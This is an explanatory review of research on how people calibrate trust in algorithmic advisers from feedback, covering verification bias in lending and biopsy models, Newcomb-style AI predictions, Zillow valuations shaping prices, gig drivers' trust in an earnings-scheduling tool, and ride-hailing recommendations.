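The same reasoning helps to explain why people in Jones and colleagues' experiments couldn't tell the assistants apart without the correct answers. In the introductory conversations, the helpful assistant agreed with a participant's two correct answers and disagreed with the two wrong ones. The unhelpful assistant did the reverse. Anyone who judged by agreement would have given each assistant two out of four. Jones and colleagues balanced the conversations this way on purpose, and they acknowledge that it may have stopped people from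 learning through agreement. Outside the laboratory, agreement would give at least a weak clue to people who are right more often than not.

### Later tests of agreement

Later experiments have given mixed support to the idea that agreement increases reliance. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. The first 15 cases included ten difficult ones, on which the AI agreed with the participant nine times, five times or once. Only some participants saw the true outcomes.

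Agreement had little effect on how much people relied on the AI in the next 15 cases. Without outcome feedback, there were signs that people relied on it more after five agreements than after one, but nine agreements brought no further increase. This needn't contradict Lu and Yin, who varied agreement on cases where people felt sure, because agreement is weaker evidence about the AI when people are unsure. The study also divided its participants among 18 conditions, so it could have missed a modest effect.

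When people saw no outcomes, going from one agreement with the AI to five raised their confidence in their own predictions by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. An AI that shares someone's mistakes could therefore make them surer of those mistakes, even if they don't come to rely on it more.

People who saw the outcomes relied on the AI less, whereas feedback increased reliance in the dating task of Ahn and colleagues. The AI's accuracy may explain the difference. The dating model was right about 79% of the time and the re-arrest models only 66%, so people who saw the re-arrest outcomes saw more errors.

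*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments on whom people choose to ask for advice. The 360 participants tried out two computer-generated advisers and then picked one of them for each further question. Six of the experiments used questions about the dates of historical events. The table shows how often people picked the first adviser in each pair.

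| Pair of advisers | Correct answers not shown | Correct answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate against less accurate | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing against less agreeing | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate against agreeing | 49% | 83% |

Each figure comes from only 28 to 39 people, and the difference in the middle row is not significant. The other two are clear.

The formula for agreement explains why people failed to find the more accurate adviser in the first row. They answered about 59% of the questions correctly themselves, so an adviser that was right 80% of the time agreed with them on 55%, and one that was right 59% of the time agreed on 52%. That difference was too small to notice in 15 questions with each adviser. In a simpler task, judging which of two boxes held more dots, people were right 71% of the time and had 60 trials with each adviser. They picked the more accurate adviser 57%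 of the time without ever seeing a correct answer.

In the last row, the accurate adviser's dates were off by 4 years on average, and the agreeing adviser's were off by 16. When people weren't shown the correct answers, they still chose the agreeing adviser about half the time.

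## When acting on the estimate hides or changes the outcome

A gap between an AI's estimate and the outcome can mislead even someone who reasons well about it. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the experimenters decided who saw the correct answers, but outside the laboratory, people's own decisions often determine which outcomes they see. A lender who refuses an applicant, for example, never learns whether that person would have repaid. An estimate can also change the outcome it predicts. If a high valuation leads a seller to ask for more money and a buyer to pay it, the sale price makes the valuation look more accurate than it was.

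### A lender who learns only from loans

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) present a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine and finds out whether it was right only after deciding to act. They call this *verification bias*. Their main example is a doctor deciding on biopsies, but the model also fits a lender:

1. An applicant arrives. The lender forms a judgement, yes or no, and the machine gives its own.
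2. The machine is either better or worse than the lender. The lender knows how accurate each kind would be, but not which kind this one is.
3. The lender combines both judgements, giving the machine's more weight the more likely it is to be the better kind, and lends if repayment is likely enough.
4. After a loan, the lender sees whether the applicant repaid and uses Bayes' rule to revise the belief about the machine. After a refusal, the belief stays the same.

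Suppose 70% of applicants would repay, and a loan is worth making if the chance of repayment is at least 70%. The lender correctly judges 80% of the applicants who would repay and 80% of those who would not. A better machine would correctly judge 90% of each group, while a worse one would correctly judge 60% of the first group and 70% of the second. The table shows the results for 100 applicants, with profit measured in units of what one repaid loan earns.

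| Decisions follow | Loans repaid | Defaults | Good applicants refused | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's own judgement | 56 | 6 | 14 | 42 |
| A better machine | 63 | 3 | 7 | 56 |
| A worse machine | 42 | 9 | 28 | 21 |

With these numbers, a lender who is more than 64% sure that the machine is better should follow its recommendation. Below 55%, the lender should ignore it. Between 55% and 64%, the lender should make the loan if either the lender's own judgment or the machine's recommendation is to approve it.

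Now suppose the machine is worse, but the lender starts out 90% sure that it is better, and so follows it. A better machine approves 90% of good applicants and a worse one 60%, so each repaid loan multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A better machine approves 10% of bad applicants and a worse one 30%, so each default divides the odds by 3. After 100 applicants, the odds have changed by a factor of

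1.5⁴² / 3⁹ ≈ 1,264

The lender started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a false belief and now has odds of about 11,000 to 1. Following the machine halves the profit, yet each further batch of loans, on average, makes the lender more confident in the machine. An early run of defaults could still stop this, but a lender who starts at 90% confidence has at least a two-in-three chance of never losing trust in the worse machine.

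The lender misjudges the machine because they see the good applicants it approves repay, but never find out that the 28 good applicants it refuses would have repaid too. A sceptical lender avoids this mistake because they lend on their own judgement and make some loans the machine would have refused, which tests its refusals as well as its approvals. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if good cases are common enough (more than 58% of applicants in this example), the lender's belief about a worse machine eventually settles on either the truth or its opposite, depending on chance.

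### A doctor who never makes up their mind

When good reasons to act are rare, a better machine can have the opposite problem. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of disease is at least 20%, and the accuracy figures are the same as before. A doctor who follows a better machine for 100 patients will do 18 biopsies that find the disease and 8 that don't. The odds that the machine is better are then multiplied by 1.5¹⁸/3⁸, or about 0.22, even though it did exactly as well as a better machine should. This happens because the doctor saw the 8 false alarms but got no confirmation that the machine was right about the 72 healthy patients who weren't biopsied.

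The doctor then returns to their own judgement, does biopsies on some patients whom the machine would have spared, and finds that the machine was usually right about them. The doctor starts to trust and follow the machine again, and the cycle repeats. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* describes this person as hesitating forever, never fully ignoring the machine but regularly overruling it.

ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a press release from the researchers' business school, presents this as an alternative explanation to algorithm aversion. Someone who keeps overruling a good machine may not be prejudiced against machines.

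### What would correct the belief

The lender in the model learns nothing from refusals, which is an avoidable mistake. Out of 100 applicants, a worse machine refuses about 27 whom the lender would have accepted, and a better machine refuses 11. The number of these refusals is therefore evidence of the machine's quality, even if nobody ever finds out whether those applicants would have repaid. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a person who takes such cases fully into account always learns the truth eventually. In the lending example, giving these cases about a third of their proper weight would be enough.

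The lender could also look at the default rate. With a worse machine, 9 of 51 loans (18%) default, compared with the roughly 5% expected from a better machine. The model therefore explains how people could go wrong if they overlook what they can't check, but it includes no data on how often they do.

Over-reacting to visible errors can help when many other errors stay hidden. According to the model's formulas, a lender who counted each visible error of the machine twice would reach the right conclusion about either kind of machine, because the extra weight makes up for the hidden errors. A lender who counted each visible error three times could permanently reject a better machine, so people would need some luck to over-react by the right amount.

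A more reliable remedy is to approve a few randomly chosen applicants the lender would otherwise refuse. About six in ten of them would repay if the machine is worse, but only two in ten if it is better. The lender loses some money on these loans but gets good evidence of whether the machine is worse or better.

### An AI that predicts which boxes people will take

In lending, the machine's prediction doesn't affect whether a borrower can repay. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied a case where people respond to the prediction itself. Their task adapts Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices.

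Participants see two boxes. Box A always contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. They can take both boxes or only Box B. They read that an AI has already predicted their choice and that the prediction determined what is in Box B:

| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Person takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

The contents can no longer change, so taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking only Box B. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may reason that people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it, while people who take both usually find it empty. By that reasoning, taking only Box B pays more on average if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time.

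The AI made no real predictions. In the first study, with 200 people, 41% took only Box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random picker wheel filled the box. In the second, with 601 people, 42% to 45% did so with an AI and 15.3% with a random generator. In a third study, which used imaginary situations such as a job search, a prediction from a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than one from an AI.

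Belief in the AI's accuracy explains only part of this. People in the second study expected the AI to be right about 62% of the time on average, which is too low to justify leaving the dollar. Those who took one box were hardly more confident in the AI than those who took both. Some participants wrote that they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI predicted. That makes little sense here, because a person who takes only Box B after the AI predicted "both" gets nothing.

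### Five rounds with feedback

In the fourth study, 201 people made the choice five times. After each round they saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and their earnings. The AI always predicted "only Box B" for about half of them and "both boxes" for the rest. Participants didn't know that the predictions never changed.

| The AI always predicted | Taking only Box B paid | Taking both paid | Share taking only Box B |
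|---|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $4 | Stayed at about half |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1 | Fell to 30.6% by the last round |

Naito and Shirado stress that 30.6% is still twice the 15.3% in the random condition of their second study (p = 0.003). Their claim that the effect survived five consecutive failed predictions is too strong. People made their last choice after four rounds of feedback, and a prediction of "both" failed only when the person took one box. Anyone who took both boxes in all four rounds saw the AI succeed every time. The 30.6% covers the whole group, so it doesn't show how many people still took one box after watching the AI fail repeatedly.

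The comparison with 15.3% is also between two separate studies, though both recruited people through Prolific at about the same time and used nearly the same screens. It still shows that feedback did not lower the share to the level among people who had made a single choice with a random generator.

Comparing the two studies can't show that the AI caused the remaining difference, because people weren't randomly assigned between them. People in the five-round study were choosing for the fifth time, while those in the other study were choosing for the first. The bonus in the five-round study also depended on average earnings, so each choice was worth a fifth as much, and some people may have gambled more freely. The baseline isn't stable either. In the first study, 26% took one box in the random condition, and the difference between 26% and 30.6% could easily be due to chance.

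A group that played five rounds with a random generator would have been a better comparison. Naito and Shirado left out such a group because they thought a random generator couldn't convey a consistent expectation about a person without deception. The difference between the two prediction policies is the firmest result, since each person was randomly assigned to one of them.

### More accurate without improving

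Across both groups, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. The AI made the same prediction every time, so the rise came from changes in the participants. This is a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a prediction that helps bring about what it predicts.

The payoffs alone could explain the increase, even if people didn't believe in the AI's powers. A prediction of "both" left Box B empty, so people who took only that box earned nothing and had a good reason to switch to taking both. Switching made the prediction correct. A prediction of "only Box B" gave people no such reason to do as predicted, and its accuracy hardly changed.

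Participants' average belief about the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%, but the two groups' beliefs moved in opposite directions. According to the published regression, the belief rose from about 56% to 60% in the group whose AI always predicted "both" and fell from about 59% to 54% in the other group. People were learning from what they saw, and the 60% was even a little low, since that AI was right about 69% of the time in the last round. It would be a mistake to treat that accuracy as a sign of skill and expect the AI to do as well when its predictions don't affect what people earn.

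Some participants had the same problem as the lender. A person who took only Box B all five times, and whose AI always predicted that choice, saw five correct predictions and earned $3 each time. They would have had to take both boxes at least once to find out that the AI would have made the same prediction whatever they chose.

### House valuations that influence prices

The US property website Zillow publishes an automated valuation, the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. Homes with higher valuations sell for more, but that could be because the valuations are accurate. To test whether they also influence prices, researchers need to study changes in the valuations of unchanged homes.

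Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, found such changes in Zillow's software updates. They collected the web pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks for two years. Zillow updated its algorithm in April, June and October 2019, and the valuations of most homes suddenly changed. Fu and colleagues calculated how each update changed the value the algorithm gave to features such as floor area, and used only the variation in valuations that came from these changes. Their method assumes that buyers and sellers didn't happen to change their own views of the same features in the same way at the same time, which seems reasonable.

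A 1% increase in a home's valuation before it went on the market raised the asking price by 0.73%, or by 0.58% when the researchers looked only at the weeks around each update. Once the asking price was set, a 1% higher valuation raised the sale price by 0.08%, though this estimate comes from only 1,059 sales and is weaker without the June update. But Yu (2020) also found, in 120,482 sales around Philadelphia, that sale prices respond to outside shocks to the valuation.

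If a share k of an estimate's error passes into the outcome, then

visible gap = (1 − k) × gap without any influence

Suppose a home would have sold for $300,000, but buyers see a valuation of $330,000. If k is 0.08 and the asking price is held fixed, the home sells for about $302,400, and the visible gap shrinks from $30,000 to $27,600. This distortion is small, although the valuation may add to it by affecting the asking price. If k were 1, the gap would disappear however bad the estimate was. k can also be negative. When an app predicts a traffic jam and many drivers take another road, the jam may not form, which makes a good forecast look wrong.

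Home valuations and asking prices influence each other. After a home goes on the market, Zillow moves its valuation towards the asking price. In March 2022, the company reported a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. Someone who compares a listed home's valuation with its sale price a few weeks later is therefore partly testing the seller's judgement, and would be wrong to expect the same accuracy for a home that isn't for sale.

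This loop could in theory make an error persist, because the prices of sold homes also feed into the valuations of similar homes. Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 homes and raised all their valuations by 20% on average. Prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks, because each step passed on only part of the error. In the real data, price disturbances from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic also faded within months.

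An estimate's influence isn't always harmful. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) reports a later study in which Zillow's valuations made the market more efficient and particularly benefited lower-income neighbourhoods, even though they were sometimes less accurate there.

Homeowners may also misjudge Zillow's past accuracy if they rely on the site's chart of a home's past valuations. The chart shows what the current algorithm would have estimated from the data available then, which can differ a lot from the figure people saw at the time. An owner who compares an old sale price with the chart may find only a small gap, even if the valuation displayed before the sale was far off.

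## Drivers who compare predicted with actual earnings

Drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash can compare an estimate of their earnings with the result after every day's work. Chen and colleagues followed 51 of these drivers while they used a scheduling tool for up to seven days. Drivers reported more trust in the tool when its estimate had seemed right, mainly on the first day, but this had little direct effect on whether they planned to keep relying on it. Their earnings also depended on luck, their own choices and what other drivers did, so low earnings did not necessarily mean that the estimate was bad.

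### The tool and its estimates

Chen and colleagues recruited the drivers in September 2023 through Gridwise, an assistant app for gig drivers. The drivers worked in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago or Houston. Each driver told the tool when they were free and chose one of two goals: to earn as much as possible in a limited number of hours, or to reach an earnings target in as few hours as possible. The tool then recommended which hours to work.

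The tool's estimate for each hour of the week was the average that drivers in the same city and on the same platforms had earned in that hour in August 2023. The data covered roughly 100,000 to 300,000 jobs per city. The tool didn't adjust its estimates to what participants actually earned. Chen and colleagues didn't emphasise to drivers that the tool used AI or optimisation, so the results may reflect how people treat a forecast more than how they treat something they think of as AI.

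On each working day, drivers received their schedule by email half an hour before they were free to start. They could ignore it without losing any of their payment for taking part. In a survey that evening, they were asked how their earnings compared with the estimate, how far they agreed with three statements about trust, and whether they would rely on the tool more, less or about the same the next day.

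Chen and colleagues randomly gave each driver one of four displays:

| Display | What it showed | Drivers | Reached day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly figure | Average earnings for the week and for each hour | 13 | 6 |
| Daily figures | Average earnings for each day and for each hour | 14 | 10 |
| Ranges | Pessimistic, average and optimistic earnings for the week and for each hour | 12 | 7 |
| Ranges with hedged wording | The same ranges, with more cautious wording | 12 | 11 |

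### Trust after good and bad days

Drivers felt they had earned about as much as the tool estimated after 49% of interactions, more after 23% and less after 28%. These figures come from drivers' memories, which may not be very reliable. In later interviews, most drivers couldn't recall whether their earnings had differed much from the estimates until the interviewer prompted them. The survey also didn't record the size of the difference, so it can't show whether people become less sensitive to each extra dollar of error as errors grow, as the 2020 forecasting studies suggest.

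In the first version of the analysis, the model's starting value for daily trust was 3.70 out of 5 when earnings seemed to reach the estimate and 3.16 when they didn't. The difference shrank by 0.12 points a day, so it would have disappeared between the fourth and fifth days. It shrank because trust rose by 0.13 points a day on days when earnings seemed to miss the estimate, but hardly changed on the other days.

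Taken literally, the model implies that by the seventh day drivers trusted the tool more when it had been wrong. This is probably a side effect of fitting straight lines to the data, because the drivers' actual scores differed clearly on the first day and overlapped a lot from the second day on.

A miss should matter less as a driver gains experience. Under the counting rule, a driver who starts with a belief of 70% and a prior strength of 3 should lower that belief by 17.5 points after a miss on the first day, but by only 7 points after a miss on the seventh day if the belief is 70% just before that miss.

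The daily trust questions had little to do with accuracy. Drivers rated whether the schedule was easy to follow, whether it gave them all the information they needed, and whether they had followed it when unsure. A driver could agree more with the first two statements just from getting used to the tool, and the third is closer to compliance than to trust. Drivers rated the tool and recalled their earnings in the same survey, so a good mood could have raised both the ratings and the recalled earnings.

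A revised analysis compared days when earnings felt about the same as the estimate with all other days, including those when drivers earned more than estimated. The pattern was similar, with a starting difference of 0.42 points. But drivers may not mind an estimate that is too low. One said in an interview that she would have followed the schedule more consistently if she had been earning more than it predicted. Counting days with higher earnings as errors may therefore hide a stronger reaction to shortfalls.

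### Reliance and the drivers who left

The revised analysis scored reliance as 1 if a driver planned to rely on the tool more the next day, 0 if about the same and −1 if less. Drivers who didn't complete the next day's activities also scored −1. The average score was 0.04. The score measures a planned change in reliance rather than how much a driver relied on the tool, so a driver who followed every recommendation and one who ignored them all would both score 0 if they planned to carry on as before.

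In the first version of the analysis, which counted a missed survey as 0, modelled reliance was 0.625 when earnings seemed to reach the estimate and 0.411 when they didn't. In the revised analysis, whether the estimate had felt accurate had no significant direct effect on reliance. Drivers who trusted the tool more were more likely to keep relying on it, and this link grew stronger during the week. On days when the estimate felt inaccurate, modelled reliance fell over the week for drivers with trust below about 3.8 and rose for those with higher trust. But trust and reliance were only weakly related overall. Each accounted for about 10% of the variation in the other, and some drivers consistently reported high reliance and lower trust.

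Missing surveys make these results hard to interpret. Of the 51 drivers, 44 completed at least one day with the tool, and 33 finished the study with a full week of answers. Someone who missed a survey may have stopped trusting the tool, or may have had an unrelated reason, such as a sick child. Finishing isn't clear evidence of reliance either, because drivers could earn the $20 completion bonus while ignoring the schedule.

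Average trust rose during the week among drivers who finished. This resembles the laboratory experiments in which people relied more on a good AI after repeated feedback. But Chen and colleagues couldn't reach those who left, whose trust may have fallen, and they had no comparison group that used the tool without learning its results.

### Ranges and hedged wording

Showing a range could prepare people for error by changing which estimates they consider wrong. Suppose a driver's daily earnings follow a bell curve around $160, with a standard deviation of $30. The driver will earn within $10 of $160 on only about one day in four, but between $130 and $190 on about two days in three. The driver may therefore think the tool is usually wrong if it shows only $160, but usually right if it shows the range.

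Before the first day of driving, average trust was highest among drivers who saw plain ranges (4.18), followed by those who saw daily figures (3.63), hedged ranges (3.37) and the weekly figure (3.34). Trust in the plain-range group was significantly higher than in the weekly-figure group (p = 0.028) and the hedged-range group (p = 0.037), though each group had only 12 to 14 people. No driver had yet compared an estimate with a day's earnings, so these scores can't show that ranges help people accept a wrong estimate.

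The results for the following week are weaker. Trust grew by 0.10 points a day more with ranges than with the weekly figure, and reliance by 0.14, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.070 and 0.060). Chen and colleagues still conclude that ranges helped drivers maintain trust and reliance. The daily figures had a slightly larger effect on the growth of trust, 0.11 points a day, which was significant (p = 0.035), but the researchers set this result aside because they saw no meaningful trend in the daily averages. They seem right to be cautious about it, but the evidence for ranges should be treated just as cautiously.

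The published models estimate the effect of the display and the effect of a seemingly accurate estimate separately. They don't compare how far trust falls after a miss with and without ranges, so they can't establish whether ranges reduce that fall.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that the hedged wording undid the benefits of ranges, but their groups were too small to settle whether it did. On day 6, reliance averaged 0.71 with plain ranges and −0.18 with hedged ones. The difference was significant, but four displays and seven days allow 42 such comparisons, and about two would be significant by chance alone. More drivers with the hedged version reached the last day, 11 of 12 compared with 7 of 12, although this difference could also easily be chance. The first version of the paper had linked hedged wording to higher reliance and fewer dropouts.

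The hedged wording changed whose earnings the estimate was about, as well as expressing doubt. In the plain version, drivers read "it is estimated that you will earn" a certain amount. In the hedged version, they read what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking about other drivers doesn't help someone who wants to know what they will earn themselves. A phrase such as "you might earn" could have a different effect.

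Other studies of showing uncertainty have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues cite one in which confidence scores increased reliance and another in which charts of possible outcomes reduced it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that people check a language model's answers differently depending on the level of detail at which its uncertainty is shown. Chen and colleagues think a display works best when it suits the decision. A driver can plan around a low and a high figure more easily than around a probability curve.

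### How drivers explained a shortfall

Seven drivers gave interviews after the week. Some recognised that an estimate could be wrong for reasons other than a fault in the tool. Two said that their earnings also depended on their own decisions, such as which rides they accepted. Another mentioned surges, which are temporary price rises when demand is high. He had not seen any ranges that might have made him think of surges, though.

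Two other drivers struggled with the idea that the estimates might reflect drivers with different habits from theirs. One of them thought nobody would work for the $4 or $5 an hour at the bottom of a range, even though the hedged wording was meant to make him consider where such figures came from. He also had a target of $30 an hour and lost interest because most estimates were below it. He objected partly to the low earnings the tool predicted, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't have changed that.

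Drivers can be disappointed even when a predicted range is correct. One driver, who had not seen the ranges, gave the example of a forecast of $12 to $18 an hour, where someone who had hoped for $18 might feel let down by earning $14. Another driver, who always earned more than the average, treated the average as the low end of what he could expect, which was sensible because the estimate was based on other people.

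Three drivers said that inaccurate estimates made them less willing to follow the schedule, and three said that the first day or two affected their willingness for the rest of the week. But four of the seven mostly kept to their existing routines and used the tool as a reference. The weekly and daily totals were estimates for a driver who followed the recommended schedule, so someone who worked six hours instead of the recommended eight and earned less than the estimate learned little about the tool's accuracy.

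Some drivers also used the estimates as goals. A driver who keeps working until they have earned the predicted amount makes the estimate look accurate. Daily totals don't account for the extra hours, so earnings per hour are a better comparison.

### What a week of shortfalls should change

A driver who keeps earning less than the estimate needs to separate bad luck from a lasting difference between themselves and the average driver. Suppose the estimate is $25 an hour, drivers' lasting differences from the average have a standard deviation of $4, and a single day's luck has a standard deviation of $6. If a driver earns $19 an hour on the first day, the share of the $6 shortfall that they should expect to last is

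4² / (4² + 6²) = 16/52 ≈ 0.31

Drivers should therefore expect to earn about $2 an hour less than the estimate from then on. If they average $6 an hour less than the estimate over seven days, they should expect a lasting shortfall of about $4.50 an hour, because good and bad luck will have partly averaged out.

Whether they should also stop following the schedule depends on their goal. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible in 20 hours a week only needs to know which hours pay best. If the estimate is $4.50 too high for every hour, the order of the hours stays the same, so the schedule is still the best one.

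The error matters more to a driver with an earnings target. If they want $150 a day and the tool predicts $25 an hour, it will recommend six hours, in which they will earn only about $123. To earn $150, they could keep using the tool but enter a target of about $183. Lyft's Earnings Assistant, launched in April 2025, also plans a driver's day around the amount they want to earn, according to AIM Research's *Lyft’s New AI Feature Could Transform the Future of Gig Work*.

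### When the algorithm serves the whole platform

The schedule tool worked towards each driver's own goal. Ride-hailing platforms also recommend where idle drivers should wait, but they may do so to balance supply and demand across a city. A driver's interests can therefore differ from the platform's even if the algorithm works perfectly. *Vehicle Rebalancing Under Adherence Uncertainty* (2024) attributes much of the imbalance between supply and demand to drivers acting independently, and notes that existing methods typically assume drivers will follow every recommendation.

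Suppose ten drivers are waiting at a station. Six passengers will soon want rides from the station, and four will want rides from a stadium. Each driver can take one passenger, each ride pays $12, and driving to the stadium costs $3. The platform asks four of the drivers to go there.

| What the drivers do | Each driver at the stadium earns | Each driver at the station expects | Total for all ten |
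|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | – | $7.20 | $72 |
| All four move | $9 | $12 | $108 |
| Three move and one refuses | $9 | $10.29 | $99 |

The driver who refuses to move expects $10.29 instead of $9, because seven drivers then compete for six passengers at the station. The refusal lowers the ten drivers' combined expected earnings by $9 and leaves one passenger without a ride. If all four refused, each would expect only $7.20, so all four are better off if they can agree to move. The platform could solve the problem by paying $1.50 to each driver who moves, or by having the drivers take turns moving.

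Feedback can mislead drivers about whether a recommendation was wrong. A driver who follows the recommendation to move earns $9 and may hear that those who stayed earned $12. The recommendation will look like an error to that driver, even though it achieved what the platform wanted. More days of the same feedback would make the driver more certain that following the advice doesn't pay, and from their own point of view, they would be right.

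Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, studied the introduction of location recommendations on a large Asian platform. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their past experience of that place and time, or when other drivers were doing something different. Liu and colleagues describe both as causes of algorithm aversion, but they point out that algorithms with system-wide aims can also confuse drivers and conflict with their incentives.

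If aversion means rejecting an algorithm that does better, whether a refusal counts as aversion depends on whom the algorithm does better for. In the example, it does better for the ten drivers together but worse for the one who refuses. To judge whether a real driver made a mistake, researchers would need to compare the driver's expected earnings from following the recommendation and from ignoring it. The platform's total revenue doesn't show which choice would earn that driver more.

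Even if an algorithm is designed only to benefit the driver, the driver's own experience is useful evidence. Suppose earnings at a certain place and time vary from one evening to the next with a standard deviation of $8, and the algorithm's estimate of this driver's average earnings there has a typical error of $4. The driver should give the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.67 after working there on two evenings, but only 0.17 after 20, because the driver's own average becomes more accurate. Drivers may have to gather that experience alone. Jiang and Sinchaisri (2025) point out that gig workers lack the usual support of coworkers, supervisors and mentors, and often learn by trial and error.

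On the ridesharing platform, however, Liu and colleagues found that more experienced drivers copied their peers less and adopted the algorithm more, as did drivers for whom it had produced good outcomes. General experience may therefore affect adoption differently from experience of one particular place. Greater adoption after good outcomes is what one would expect if drivers learn from feedback.

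Following other drivers is harder to defend. Their choices may reflect useful knowledge, but if they are copying each other, 20 cars in one place may be no better evidence than the first car. A crowd also means more competition for passengers. When an algorithm spreads drivers out, most of them will be somewhere other than where it sends any given driver. In the example, each of the four drivers sees six colleagues stay at the station, but that doesn't mean the six disagree with the advice.

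Drivers' experience can also be incomplete. Someone who always waits at the airport knows what the airport pays but not what they would have earned elsewhere, just as a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. He and Xiahou (2025), in *AI, Belief Calibration, and Human Decision-Making*, registered a field experiment with taxi drivers to study this kind of problem. They planned to give drivers information through a taxi app and test whether they spent less time in long queues at transport hubs, which drivers join even though they earn less by doing so. If better information raises drivers' incomes, their earlier choices were mistakes in a way that the lender's refusal is not.

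### Tips that take practice

People who follow advice may also get a bad result because of how they carried it out. This is most likely in tasks with many steps, where a tip covers only part of the strategy. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri studied a computer game in which players manage a kitchen and try to complete four burger orders in as few time steps as possible. After two rounds, the chef leaves, and the players continue for four more rounds with a sous-chef and a slower server.

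In an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with 1,011 people, some players received a tip from an algorithm to let the server cook two of the four burgers. The tip seems wrong because the server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef takes only 8. Yet 19% of the people who received it found the best solution by the last round, compared with under 1% of the others. Only 24% to 48% followed the algorithm's tip, depending on the round, while 83% to 88% followed a more intuitive tip from earlier players to let the server cook once. The two tips gave different advice, so this gap doesn't show that people dislike algorithms.

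Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of 247 players who had received the algorithm's tip. One player tried it in the first round after the chef left and needed 41 steps. That player then went back to letting the server cook once, which took 38 steps every time. Another player followed the tip from the start, needed 36 steps, and then reached the minimum of 34 in all three remaining rounds. Both had the same tip, so their results differed because of how they fitted it into the rest of their plans. The first player's bad result was weak evidence against the tip, because it didn't show what the tip could achieve with practice.

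In a follow-up with 60 new players, 57% agreed that bad outcomes had kept them from using the tip at some point. Players who agreed more strongly had been less willing to follow it. The correlation between their agreement and their stated intention to follow the tip was −0.12 before the first of the four rounds, when nobody had yet tried it, and −0.36, −0.46 and −0.34 before the next three. This fits the idea that bad results put people off. However, players reported the effect of bad outcomes only at the end, and some may have blamed them to justify a decision they had made for other reasons.

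Players' intentions also only weakly predicted their behaviour in this game. Planning to follow the tip did not correlate significantly with following it until the last two rounds, when the correlations were still only about 0.3. Some players lost count of how often the server had cooked, and others couldn't work out how to fit the tip into their plan. Someone who looked only at compliance could mistake these difficulties for distrust.

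Worry about pay was as common an obstacle as bad outcomes (both 57%), but it had no clear link to players' intentions. One player in the earlier experiment complained of missing bonuses while trying the tip. The algorithm chose the tip for its long-run benefit, but players had only four rounds to make up for what they lost while learning it.

The player who needed 41 steps with the tip and 38 without it could try the tip again. If another failed attempt would also take 3 extra steps, and a successful one would save 4 steps in that round and every later one, then trying again with three rounds left is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20%. In the last round, the chance has to be above 43%. Giving up after one bad result can therefore be a mistake early in a job but the right choice near the end. Lee and Sinchaisri suggest showing workers how others succeeded after bad first results,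 which would give them a better idea of the chance of success.
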